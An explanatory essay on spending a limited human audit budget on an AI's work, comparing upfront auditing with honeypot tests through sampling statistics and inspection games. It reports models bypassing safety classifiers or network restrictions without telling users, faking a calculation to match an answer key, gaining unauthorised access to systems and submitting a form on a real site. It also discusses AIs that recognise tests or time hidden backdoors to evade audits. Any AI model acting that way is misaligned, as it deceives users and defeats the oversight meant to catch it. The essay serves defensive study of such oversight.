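# Upfront auditing and honeypotting: two ways to spend a human audit budget on an AI's work

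## What are the two ways to spend a human audit budget?

Upfront auditing and honeypotting are two strategies for using a small amount of human review to find out whether an AI system misbehaves. In upfront auditing, people carefully check the first real tasks the system completes after it goes into use. In honeypotting, they stage tasks where the system could misbehave without causing real harm, and watch whether it does. The name comes from computer security, where a honeypot is a decoy machine placed on a network to attract intruders. Both strategies look for more than ordinary error. A typical worry is an AI that usually writes good code but occasionally hides a fault in it on purpose.

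An organisation that could check everything would need neither strategy.

### Why human review is scarce

AI systems now produce more work than people can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company statements that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also measures human review in more than 2,100 open-source code repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Formal sign-off fell less, and people still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. But for accounts that push through hundreds of changes a quarter, the share with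 any human review dropped below 30%.

Comments per line are a rough measure of attention. The ratio falls when a reviewer writes the same five comments on a change twice as long, and open-source projects may differ from those inside an AI company. Still, those figures are hard to read as a sign that human checking has kept pace.

Human oversight does not have to fall behind forever. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, distinguish oversight capacity (how much checking an organisation can do) from oversight demand (how much checking its AI work needs), and list ways automation could raise or lower each. Automation may free researchers to spend more time checking. AI systems also leave longer logs than human workers do, and more capable systems may make fewer errors. But they also produce more work to check per hour, and people who stop doing hands-on work may lose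 the knowledge they need to spot faults. For now, most reviewers have a fixed number of hours and must choose where to spend them.

Here, an audit is a careful check of one piece of the AI's work by a trusted human. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for an outside examination of a whole company's safety claims and practices, and the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose test whether staff understand the work they have approved. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because systems keep changing. This also applies to checks of individual pieces of work, since clean results lose some of their value when the developer updates the model.

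### Control evaluations

Much of the thinking about scarce human review comes from control evaluations, which test safety measures on the assumption that the AI may be trying to defeat them. A blue team designs the safety measures, and a red team chooses how the AI under test misbehaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the red team as controlling every untrusted model in the scenario and trying to cause safety violations despite the safeguards.

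The result is judged on how much harm gets through and how much useful work the AI still delivers. Either measure is easy to perfect alone, since a blue team could block all harm by discarding every output or keep all the useful work by accepting every output. Human review is treated as limited because a blue team with unlimited trusted experts could have them redo the work.

Two settings matter for the comparison. In one, a trusted monitor, which is a weaker AI believed to be safe, reads everything the AI produces and gives each output a suspicion score. People then audit the outputs with the highest scores. This lets limited human effort cover much more work, but Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attacks. People never see a harmful output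 that gets a low score. The ranking also doesn't determine how many audits people should reserve for early work or for tests they create themselves.

In the other setting, the AI writes code that might contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that passes ordinary tests but that someone can later trigger. Code suits this kind of study because people can run it to see whether it works. But running it rarely reveals a backdoor, because the program gives the right answer on every input except the one its author had in mind. Somebody has to read the code to find it. The two settings can overlap, since a monitor can also score code.

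A control evaluation does not show whether an AI would misbehave on its own, because the red team's job is to misbehave. Chan and colleagues propose a close relative, oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation instructs an AI to subvert the work and counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. They state that the resulting percentage does not show whether the AI would try this unprompted. A company could therefore know that its reviewers catch most backdoors without knowing whether its AI writes any. Upfront auditing and honeypotting both try to find that out.

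### What each strategy observes

In upfront auditing, people observe the AI's real behaviour during a short early period. The users, files and consequences are real, so there is no doubt about whether the situation was realistic. If auditors finish checking each output before it goes into use, they can also stop the faults they find. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends a similar practice called shadow mode as a stage before full release. The agent runs on real inputs, but its actions have no outside effect, and people audit the record of what it tried to do. Upfront auditing differs in that the work is meant to be used.

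Upfront auditing is limited because the auditors see only the AI's behaviour in the first days. If the AI rarely gets a chance to do damage, it may not get one in those days, and clean audits are then weak evidence of how it would have handled one.

Honeypotting observes how an AI behaves in staged situations. Testers can plant a test before release or at any time after it. They also choose the temptation, so they can test the AI on an opportunity to misbehave that might come up only once a year in real work. Google DeepMind describes the aim as a realistic scenario that the AI cannot easily tell from real use, and in which an AI with bad aims would act differently from one without them.

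For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute placed four models from 2025 in a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had them act as research assistants inside an AI company. Each model received AI research tasks, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor, in which it could do worse work than it was capable of. Another AI played the users and simulated the software tools' responses. An automated grader flagged some runs as possible sabotage. People read a sample of the flagged runs and found that every one was a false alarm, and the team found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models.

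That is mildly reassuring about those models in those scenarios. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught, or might wait for some other trigger. A planted test shows what the AI does during the test, and an AI that recognises the test as staged can behave well during it.

Planted tests are easy to confuse with planted flaws, which test the auditors or monitors instead of the AI. A planted flaw is a known fault that someone puts into work under review to measure how well these checkers find faults.

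### Detection, prevention and deterrence

People can want three different things from an audit budget, and arguments about the two strategies often go wrong by sliding between them.

Detection means finding out that the AI misbehaves, and one well-documented case may be enough. Prevention means limiting the harm done before anyone finds out. Suppose an AI hides a backdoor in 100 of 10,000 programs, spread evenly. Auditors who catch their first one at program 9,000 have detected the problem, but about 90 backdoors are already in use. An auditor can also prevent harm without detecting the misbehavior, by mistaking a backdoor for an honest bug and fixing it.

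A planted test doesn't prevent harm directly, because nothing real is at stake in it. Any protection comes from what people do with the result, such as withdrawing the AI. An upfront audit prevents harm directly, but only from the few outputs that the auditors read.

Deterrence means that the AI holds back because it expects a check. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this in computer security, a model by Carroll and Grosu in which a defender can disguise decoys as real systems and real systems as decoys, so that attackers waste their resources on decoys and avoid the real systems. Similarly, an AI might leave all tempting tasks alone if any of them could be a planted test. This requires that the AI suspects tests, cares about failing them, and cannot reliably tell which opportunities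 are real. The security model also assumes an attacker who weighs the downsides of acting, which a given AI may not do.

Deterrence also makes detection harder, because an AI that behaves well when it suspects a test leaves the same record as one that had no wish to misbehave. A deterred AI still delivers sound code, which may be all the organisation needs this month. But if the organisation is deciding whether to give the AI more freedom and less checking next year, a clean record that depends on checking is a very poor guide.

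### The running example

An organisation gives an AI 10,000 coding tasks and has a budget of 200 audits, enough for 2% of the work. If tasks arrive at 100 a day, upfront auditing covers the first two days of the 100-day deployment. The table lists six other quantities that describe the setup, with illustrative values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Symbol | Quantity | A plain instance |
|---|---|---|
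| *s* | Auditor sensitivity: the chance that an audit of a flawed output finds the flaw | Auditors read ten programs with backdoors and find eight: *s* = 0.8 |
| *o* | Opportunity share: the share of real tasks that offer a chance to misbehave | One task in ten touches login code, where a backdoor would be worth having: *o* = 0.1 |
| *a* | Take-up: the probability that the AI takes such a chance | The AI hides a backdoor in one login task out of ten: *a* = 0.1 |
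| *p* | Misbehaviour rate: the share of real tasks on which the AI misbehaves, equal to *o* times *a* | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 100 of the 10,000 tasks |
| *d* | Recognition rate: the chance that the AI recognises a planted test and behaves well because of it | This happens in five planted tests out of ten: *d* = 0.5 |
| *c* | Test cost: the cost of one planted test, counted in audits | Building a test and reading the result takes as long as four audits: *c* = 4 |

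With these values, the first 200 tasks contain two flawed outputs on average, and the auditors find 1.6 of them. The same budget covers 50 planted tests, in which testers would see the AI misbehave 2.5 times on average (50 × 0.1 × 0.5). This assumes that every test offers a realistic chance to misbehave, that the AI misbehaves at its usual rate when it doesn't recognise a test, and that testers always notice when it does.

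These figures are calculated, and small differences in the inputs change them a lot. If the AI recognises nine tests in ten, the 2.5 falls to 0.5. If only one real task in a hundred offers an opportunity, the planted tests do as well as before, but the upfront audits find 0.16 flawed outputs on average, which usually means none.

Tests that the AI is less likely to recognize probably cost more. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), a survey of decoys in computer security, reports that honeypots cost more to deploy when they are harder for attackers to detect. Something similar seems to hold for AI. Souly and colleagues reverse-engineered Claude Code's tools and its pattern of requests to make their simulation convincing, because the standard version of their testing software often produced unrealistic scenes. Estimates that put both *c* and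 *d* low are therefore suspect.

The comparison draws on several kinds of evidence. Sampling statistics give the odds that a set number of checks will find a fault of a given frequency. The theory of inspection games models an inspector with few inspections and someone who would like to break a rule undetected. Experiments on language models show how often they recognise tests, though results on one generation of models may not hold for the next. The long record of real inspections of people and firms involves genuine stakes, but the inspected party fears fines and disgrace, which may mean nothing to an AI. None of this evidence comes from a trial that directly compares the two strategies. The 10,000 tasks are also hypothetical, and every figure attached to them is calculated from the assumptions stated beside it.

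## How much does a run of clean early audits prove?

Suppose the auditors in the running example check the AI's first 200 programs and find nothing wrong. How much this proves depends mostly on how rare the misbehaviour would be.

### The zero-failure bound

It is easiest to start with auditors who pick *K* tasks at random from the whole deployment. An audit turns up a flaw only if the output has one (probability *p*, the misbehaviour rate) and the auditor notices it (probability *s*, auditor sensitivity). Each audit therefore has a chance of *ps* of finding something and 1 − *ps* of coming back clean. If the audits are independent, the chance that all of them come back clean is

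(1 − *ps*)^*K*

With the running example's values (*p* = 0.01, *s* = 0.8, *K* = 200), this gives an AI that hides backdoors in 100 of its 10,000 programs about a 20% chance of passing the check.

To get from a clean run to a limit on *p*, ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became surprising. The usual convention counts anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising. Setting (1 − *ps*)^*K* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *K* × ln(1 − *ps*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *ps* is small, ln(1 − *ps*) is close to −*ps*, so *Kps* is about 3, and the 95% upper bound is

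*p* ≈ 3/(*Ks*)

When auditors catch every flaw they read, statisticians call this bound the rule of three. With 200 clean audits, the bound is 1.5%, so 10,000 outputs could still include up to about 150 flawed ones. If auditors catch only half of the flaws they read, the bound is 3%, or about 300 flawed outputs. The size of the deployment hardly affects the percentage. For a million tasks, 200 random audits would also give a bound of 1.5%, which means up to 15,000 flawed outputs.

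The bound means that if *p* were above 1.5%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 200 audits would come back clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that *p* is below 1.5%, because the probability that this particular AI misbehaves also depends on what people believed before the audits.

The bound also depends on an accurate value of *s*, because clean audits limit only the product *ps*, not *p* and *s* separately. Auditors who catch half of all honest bugs might catch only one in ten of the backdoors that a capable AI has tried to hide. The bound would then be 15%. Organisations can estimate *s* by planting flaws, but the estimate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

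### What clean audits do to a suspicion

Bayes' rule combines the audits with a starting belief. Suppose that people give a 10% chance to the AI misbehaving on 1% of tasks, and a 90% chance to it never misbehaving at all. Suppose also that auditors are perfect and never mistake an honest bug for sabotage. A well-behaved AI always passes 200 audits, and the misbehaving one passes with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. After a clean run, the probability that the AI misbehaves is

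(0.1 × 0.134) / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9) ≈ 1.5%

Suspicion drops a lot, from one in ten to about one in seventy. But if the AI would misbehave on only 0.1% of tasks, it passes 82% of the time, and suspicion falls only from 10% to about 8%. The table gives the same calculations for a third, lower rate, again assuming perfect auditors.

| Misbehaviour rate suspected | Flawed outputs in 10,000 | Chance that 200 audits all come back clean | What a 10% suspicion becomes | Clean audits needed for a 95% bound at this rate |
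|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 13% | 1.5% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 82% | 8.3% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 98% | 9.8% | about 30,000 |

In the bottom row, the organisation would need three times as many audits as it has tasks. If auditors catch only half the flaws, every number in the last column doubles.

People who suspect an AI rarely have a single rate of misbehavior in mind. If the 10% suspicion is split evenly between an AI that misbehaves on 1% of tasks and one that misbehaves on 0.1%, 200 clean audits lower the total to about 5%, and about 86% of what remains is suspicion of the AI that misbehaves less often. The audits mostly rule out frequent misbehavior, because they are bad at finding the rare kind. If a single well-placed backdoor would be a disaster, this is a poor use of 200 audits.

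Clean audits also don't settle arguments between people who started with very different beliefs, because they multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. If two people update correctly, the one who began at 50% on the 0.1% hypothesis is still at 45% after 200 clean audits, and the one who began at 10% is at 8%.

### A published rate from real use

Nobody knows which row of the table is realistic for hidden backdoors, but there are published figures for milder kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports what the company found when it monitored the model's internal use. An automated system read records of internal traffic, including some evaluation transcripts, from the final model and from earlier snapshots (versions saved during training).

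The monitoring system found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In at least one of these, the model fetched a web page by a method that its instructions ruled out and did not tell the user. The system also found answers that misrepresented how the model had reached them in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one example, the model's calculation on a multiple-choice question matched none of the options, so it guessed which one the answer key listed as correct and wrote a calculation that appeared to lead there. Attempts to get into a service by illegitimate means were rarer still. The system found no deliberate underperformance on tests, no openly malicious acts, and no long-running deception or evasion of oversight.

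At a rate of 0.01%, the top of that range, 200 random audits of single completions would have about a 2% chance of including even one case, so an organisation would learn almost nothing about this behaviour from a clean record. It would take about 30,000 clean audits to put a 95% upper bound at that level. Some reported rates are lower. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a second-hand summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. It would take about 1.5 million clean audits to put a 95% bound at that level.

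These rates don't carry straight over to the running example, because a completion is usually one response from the model and a coding agent can produce many in a single task. If each task took 100 completions and the cases were spread evenly among them, 0.01% of completions would mean about 1% of tasks, which is in the top row of the table. The true share of tasks would probably be lower, because a model that works around one restriction may try several ways to do it, so cases would cluster in the same tasks. Either way, an auditor would have to read all 100 completions to count a task as checked.

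Automated monitors also miss things, so the true rate could be higher than the observed one. Anthropic describes the attempts to get around restrictions as efforts to finish the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. How often a model cuts corners to please its user is weak evidence about how often a model would plant backdoors.

The measured rate of bad behaviour also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and led to three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After a fourth incident came to light, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four and no others as severe, or one per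 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, although the behaviour is the same. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed signs of internet access in a first pass, so in most of them the model had no obvious chance to break into an outside system.

Clean random audits bound only *p*, not take-up (*a*). A model could break a restriction nearly every time one got in its way and still do so in fewer than 0.01% of completions, if it rarely met one. This doesn't matter while the work stays the same. But if the organisation then gives the AI a job full of restrictions, the low rate is no guide to how often the AI will break them.

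Anthropic has not treated low rates as conclusive either. In July it rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 "very low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating stayed at "low" later that month in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described further cases, including one kind in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact. A handful of confirmed cases changed its assessment, which is roughly the right statistical response because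 one confirmed case proves that a behaviour exists, and thousands of clean records can only lower the estimate of how common it is.

### Why the first 200 tasks are not a random sample

Everything so far assumed that auditors draw tasks at random from the whole deployment. In upfront auditing, they instead check every one of the first 200 tasks. If the auditors are perfect, this leaves nothing to estimate about those tasks. But the organisation wants to know about the other 9,800, and the 3/(*Ks*) formula applies to them only if the early tasks resemble the later ones.

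Early tasks may well offer an AI fewer chances worth taking than later ones, because people often start a new system on small, low-stakes jobs and hand over the login code once they trust it. In the running example, one task in ten offers such a chance. Suppose that the rate is one in fifty in the first two days, while the average over the whole deployment stays at one in ten. The AI is as dangerous as before, but the calculated chance that all 200 audits come back clean rises from 20% to 73%. Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion and ignores this difference will lower it to about 2%, when the evidence supports lowering it only to about 7.5%.

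Early users can also be few and similar. Suppose the 200 tasks come from ten projects, and the AI either misbehaves throughout a project or not at all, perhaps because it targets only certain kinds of company. The auditors then have ten independent observations instead of 200. If all ten projects are clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of projects in which the AI misbehaves is still about 26%.

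The AI's behaviour may also change. Developers replace models, and even versions of the same model differ. Anthropic notes that staff who tried Opus 5 before its release complained of a condescending tone, especially in earlier snapshots. Some behaviour may depend on a situation that hasn't come up yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An AI could also hold back deliberately while people are watching closely, so the timing of audits matters.

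None of these problems shrinks as the number of early audits grows. If login tasks start in week three, auditing 400 early tasks instead of 200 halves the bound on the failure rate for early tasks but doesn't bound the rate for login tasks, which is the real concern. Anthropic's search for incidents had a similar problem at a much larger scale. The first scan covered 141,000 transcripts but left out the set containing the fourth incident, so checking the scanned transcripts more carefully would not have found it. Drawing audits at random from the full deployment would fix the sample, but the auditors would have to wait for the deployment to happen.

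### What early audits are still good for

Rare sabotage is about the hardest thing to find with 200 audits, while common faults are much easier. Suppose 10 of the first 200 programs contain an ordinary security bug. This puts the early rate of such bugs at 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.4% to 9%, which an organisation can use as a baseline. If a later batch of 200 contains 25 such bugs, chance alone would seldom explain the gap, and the organisation should find out whether the tasks, the model or the model's intentions have changed. Without the early figure, 25 bugs might seem normal. However, the baseline also includes any backdoor that an auditor mistook for an honest bug.

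Early audits can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. Any fault that affects 1.5% of the early tasks has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 200 audits. The auditor has to recognise the fault but doesn't need to have predicted it, whereas someone planting a test must first decide what to tempt the AI with.

The pilot use of Opus 5 modestly supports this. Staff and outside users reported that the model made confident claims based on invented data, often followed by theatrical retractions. Outside users also found that it sometimes did less than they asked. Anthropic says none of the feedback was fully new compared with earlier models, so the pilot mostly confirmed what was already known.

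A late check on the card provides a better example. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal records. The review pointed out that the draft omitted internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5, when it directs other AI agents, can pass their claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, which draw on about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions, had only limited coverage of work with several agents, and Anthropic plans to add more. Some existing scenarios already continue real sessions in which a model behaved recklessly, so a fault that people come across in ordinary use can become a staged test for the next model.

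## Should the audits come early or be spread over the deployment?

Random audits cover the whole deployment, but they find problems later than upfront audits do. The better choice depends on whether the AI behaves the same way throughout or chooses when to misbehave.

### An AI that misbehaves at a steady rate

Suppose the AI in the running example hides a backdoor in a random 1% of its programs throughout the deployment. Suppose also that auditors never miss a backdoor (*s* = 1), that they finish auditing each program they check before it goes into use, and that the organisation withdraws the AI as soon as they find a backdoor.

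Each audit then has a 1% chance of catching the AI, whenever it takes place. All 200 audits miss it about 13% of the time, so either schedule catches it about 87% of the time.

The schedules differ in how much harm gets through. In upfront auditing, no backdoor goes into use before the catch, because auditors have read every program so far. Harm gets through only if all 200 audits come back clean, and the remaining 9,800 programs then contain 98 backdoors on average. The expected number let through is

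0.134 × 98 ≈ 13

Now spread the audits at random over the 10,000 tasks. They divide the 9,800 unaudited programs into 201 stretches, with about 49 programs and 0.49 backdoors in each. The AI reaches a stretch only if every earlier audit came back clean. The chance of that is 1 for the first stretch, 0.99 for the second, 0.99^2 for the third and so on, so the expected number let through is

0.488 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + … + 0.99^200) ≈ 0.488 × 86.7 ≈ 42

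When auditors do catch the AI, it takes them about 69 audits on average. They reach that number on the first day if all the audits come first. If the audits are spread out, they reach it around day 35, when about 34 backdoors are already in use.

The gap between the two schedules depends a lot on the misbehaviour rate, so the table repeats the calculation for a higher and a lower rate.

| Misbehaviour rate | Chance of a catch, either schedule | Flawed outputs let through, first 200 audited | Flawed outputs let through, random 200 audited |
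|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 0 | 49 |
| 1% | 87% | 13 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 8.0 | 8.9 |

At a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%, the two schedules perform about equally, because usually neither catches anything. Early auditing helps most against frequent misbehaviour, which spread audits would also catch, but later and after more harm.

Weaker auditors narrow the gap but don't close it. If they catch half of the backdoors they read, the figures for a 1% rate become 37 and 63. The advantage disappears if the organisation fixes each backdoor it finds and keeps the AI running, since either schedule then removes two backdoors on average and lets 98 through.

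The argument so far clearly favors auditing early, but it depends on the AI misbehaving at the same rate on day 90 as on day 1. Upfront auditing misses an AI that starts misbehaving after the audits end.

### An opponent who picks the moment

Inspection games model an opponent like this. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied the classic version in the 1960s, with arms control treaties in mind. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

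The game lasts *n* periods, and the inspector can inspect in *k* of them. The smuggler may act once, in any period, or not at all. If he acts during an inspection, the inspector wins 1 and the game ends. If he acts at any other time, the inspector wins 0. If he never acts, the inspector wins *q*, a number between 0 and 1. Whatever the inspector wins, the smuggler loses. The smuggler knows how many inspections there are and sees each one as it happens.

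Write *V*(*n*, *k*) for the amount the inspector wins on average when both play as well as possible. In each period the two choose at the same moment, with these results for the inspector:

| | Smuggler acts | Smuggler waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | 1 | *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0 | *V*(*n* − 1, *k*) |

Two cases need no calculation. With no inspections left, the smuggler acts safely, so *V*(*n*, 0) = 0. With an inspection for every remaining period, he gives up, so *V*(*n*, *n*) = *q*.

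In between, the inspector has to be unpredictable. Say she inspects in the current period with probability *x*. If the smuggler acts now, she wins *x* on average. If he waits, she wins *x* × *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) + (1 − *x*) × *V*(*n* − 1, *k*). She chooses *x* to make these equal, because otherwise the smuggler would take whichever was better for him. Solving for *x* gives

*V*(*n*, *k*) = *V*(*n* − 1, *k*) / [1 + *V*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)]

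and the best chance of inspecting now is equal to *V*(*n*, *k*) itself. Maschler found a formula that gives the value without working through the periods one by one:

*V*(*n*, *k*) = *q* × [1 − C(*n* − 1, *k*) *q*^*k* / Σ C(*n* − *k* − 1 + *j*, *j*) *q*^*j*]

The sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

In an example with three periods, one inspection and *q* = 1/2, the value is 1/2 when one period is left and the inspection is unused. With two periods left, the recursion gives (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3. With three, it gives (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. The inspector therefore inspects in period 1 with probability 1/4. If she doesn't, she inspects in period 2 with probability 1/3, so the overall probability of inspecting in period 2 is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The remaining probability of 1/2 goes to period 3.

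The inspection is most likely to come last because the smuggler sees it happen and can act freely afterwards. An inspector who always inspected first would win nothing, the same as if she had no inspections. Upfront auditing is this strategy on a larger scale, if the AI knows the schedule.

The benefit of good timing is limited, though. With 10,000 periods, 200 inspections and *q* = 1/2, the value is almost exactly 0.02. No schedule can do better, because a smuggler who picks his one day at random meets an inspection 2% of the time. An AI that plans a single disastrous backdoor therefore faces at most a 2% chance of an audit, and good scheduling only prevents it from finding a time when the chance is lower.

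### When the inspection should come early

Ferguson and Melolidakis also solve a version in which a violation is possible in every period, and the best timing flips.

In their example, a firm has a truckload of toxic waste to get rid of each day. It can dispose of the load legally at a cost of *q*, or dump it in the river for free. If an inspector is watching the river that day, dumping costs the firm 1. The game continues whether or not she catches anything.

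The inspector's best strategy is now to inspect with probability *q* in every period until she has either no inspections left or as many as there are periods left. With three periods, one inspection and *q* = 1/2, she inspects in period 1 with probability 1/2 and in periods 2 and 3 with probability 1/4 each. Ferguson and Melolidakis point out that even with 20 periods and a single inspection, she should use it in the first period half of the time.

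The reversal happens because the smuggler can postpone his crime, while the firm must deal with each day's load that day. A smuggler planning a single crime loses nothing by waiting, so the inspector must save some inspections for later to keep him from outlasting her. If the firm doesn't dump today's load, it pays *q* today, and its situation tomorrow is the same either way. So only today's chance of an inspection affects today's choice, and the firm is indifferent when that chance equals *q*.

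This argument for upfront auditing is weaker than it looks. With 200 audits and 10,000 tasks, the strategy would use up the audits in roughly the first 400 tasks, but spreading them evenly would work almost exactly as well. With a 2% chance of inspection, the firm would dump every load, and every inspection would catch it. Early inspection has an advantage only when inspections are common enough to deter some dumping. In the game, the firm also keeps dumping after each catch, which leaves out the main benefit of catching it early.

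### When a catch ends the game

An organisation that finds a deliberate backdoor would presumably stop using the AI. The nearest model is in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), where the inspectee may commit many violations but the game ends when the inspector catches one.

Von Stengel lets the penalty for getting caught vary. If the penalty is *b* times the reward for one successful violation, a single inspection should be equally likely to fall in each of the first *n* − 1 periods, and 1 + *b* times as likely to fall in the last period as in any one of the others. With three periods and *b* = 1, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as in the smuggling game.

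The extra weight on the last period offsets what the inspectee learns by waiting. If the inspection has already happened by then, he can violate safely. If it hasn't, he knows it must come now, so he complies and avoids the penalty he would have had to risk by violating earlier. If there is no penalty beyond the end of the game (*b* = 0), waiting no longer has this advantage, and the inspector should choose her periods completely at random.

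In this model, the right audit schedule also doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends. This is convenient because an organisation can't know how many backdoors its AI has already hidden or plans to hide.

For *b* = 0 and equal rewards, an inspectee who violates as often as he can commits an average of (*n* − *m*)/(*m* + 1) violations without being caught, where *n* is the number of tasks and *m* is the number of inspections. For 200 audits and 10,000 tasks this is 9,800/201, or about 49. An AI that misbehaves on every task lasts until the first audit, which comes after about 49 tasks on average. If it behaves well until the last audit has passed, only about 49 tasks remain on average. But if all the audits come in the first two days, an AI that waits for them to end can misbehave on the remaining 9,800 tasks.

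Von Stengel also considers an inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule, for example by spinning a roulette wheel in public. The inspectee then complies as long as inspections remain and violates in every period once they run out. The commitment has to be binding, because an inspector who believes the inspectee is complying would rather not inspect, and once she stops, the inspectee has no reason to comply. An audit team may also be tempted to stop after three months of clean results, which is a good reason to let a random number generator choose the tasks.

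The inspectee's final spree also depends on him knowing that the inspections are over. Auditing each task with a 2% chance, independently of the others, avoids this because the AI can never be sure that the last audit has passed. This takes 200 audits on average, but the organisation has to accept that the total will vary a little.

These games assume that the inspectee sees every inspection, but an AI may see none. Ferguson and Melolidakis mention a game by Ruckle in which both sides choose their days in advance, without watching each other. Each side does best by choosing at random. An AI that places 100 backdoors would then have 200 × 100/10,000 = 2 of them audited on average.

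### Predictable or random inspections

Economists have asked a related question, whether regulators who inspect the same firm repeatedly should do so on fixed dates or at random. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) find that the answer depends on what the inspections are for.

In their model, a firm earns money from its reputation for quality. Quality changes slowly, and the firm can make high quality more likely through effort that others can't see. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm to make an effort, it should inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so the chance of an inspection in the next week is the same however long ago the last one was. If it mainly wants to learn the firm's quality, it should inspect at fixed intervals.

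The argument for randomness is that a firm makes an effort only if the next inspection is near enough to matter. Let *w* be the smallest weight that keeps it working, where an inspection today has weight 1 and the weight shrinks at rate *ρ* with the time until the inspection comes. With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack just after an inspection, so the interval can be at most

ln(1/*w*)/*ρ*

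As the date approaches, the firm has more reason to work than it needs, and the regulator has paid for incentive that it doesn't use. A constant hazard rate keeps the weight at exactly *w* all the time, and the average interval can then be

(1 − *w*)/(*ρw*)

which is always longer. For *w* = 1/2, the intervals are 0.69/*ρ* and 1/*ρ*, so by this calculation random timing needs about 31% fewer inspections.

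Fixed intervals are better for learning, because a random inspection may come a week after the previous one, when the regulator still has a good idea of the firm's quality. If the regulator cares about both learning and effort, the best policy can combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm is not inspected for a fixed period (a "holiday"). When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a constant hazard rate.

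The best timing can also depend on how shirking affects the length of the job. Suppose that an inspection reveals all past shirking and that a worker who fails one loses the job. On a maintenance job, such as guarding a nuclear plant, shirking tends to cause a breakdown that ends the job early. A shirker has little to fear from an inspection far in the future, because the job may well be over by then, so random inspections at a constant rate are the cheapest way to keep him working. On a job that ends in a breakthrough, such as a start-up's research, shirking makes the job last longer. The shirker will still be there on the inspection date, so inspections at fixed intervals are cheapest. If shirking doesn't change how long the job lasts, both kinds of timing cost the same.

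Inspections should be spaced further apart when they are less reliable. If shirking only sometimes leaves a trace, someone who has just passed an inspection would probably pass another one the next day. In that case, fixed intervals are best even for some maintenance jobs. Where random timing is still better, it should start after a period without inspections.

When inspections can uncover past actions, their timing would make little difference against an AI that hides backdoors, because a hidden backdoor hardly changes how long a deployment lasts. But an audit of one program doesn't cover earlier programs, so an AI that passes an audit on Tuesday may have hidden a backdoor on Monday. For such audits, there is no reason to leave a gap after a clean result, and random timing works better against an AI that watches for gaps.

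One more condition is a problem for anyone with a small budget. Varas and colleagues report that Lazear, in a 2006 analysis of one-off monitoring, concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. If the threat of random checks is too weak to change anyone's behaviour, it may be better to concentrate the checks and announce where they are. In the running example, 200 audits cover 2% of all tasks but 20% of the 1,000 login tasks, and an AI that ignores a 2% risk of being audited might be deterred by a 20% risk.

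Fixed audit dates can also make sense in an AI deployment, even though the AI could in principle predict them. The organisation's uncertainty jumps whenever the developer replaces the model, so a batch of audits at that point provides more information than the same batch in a month without a change. This amounts to repeating upfront auditing at each update.

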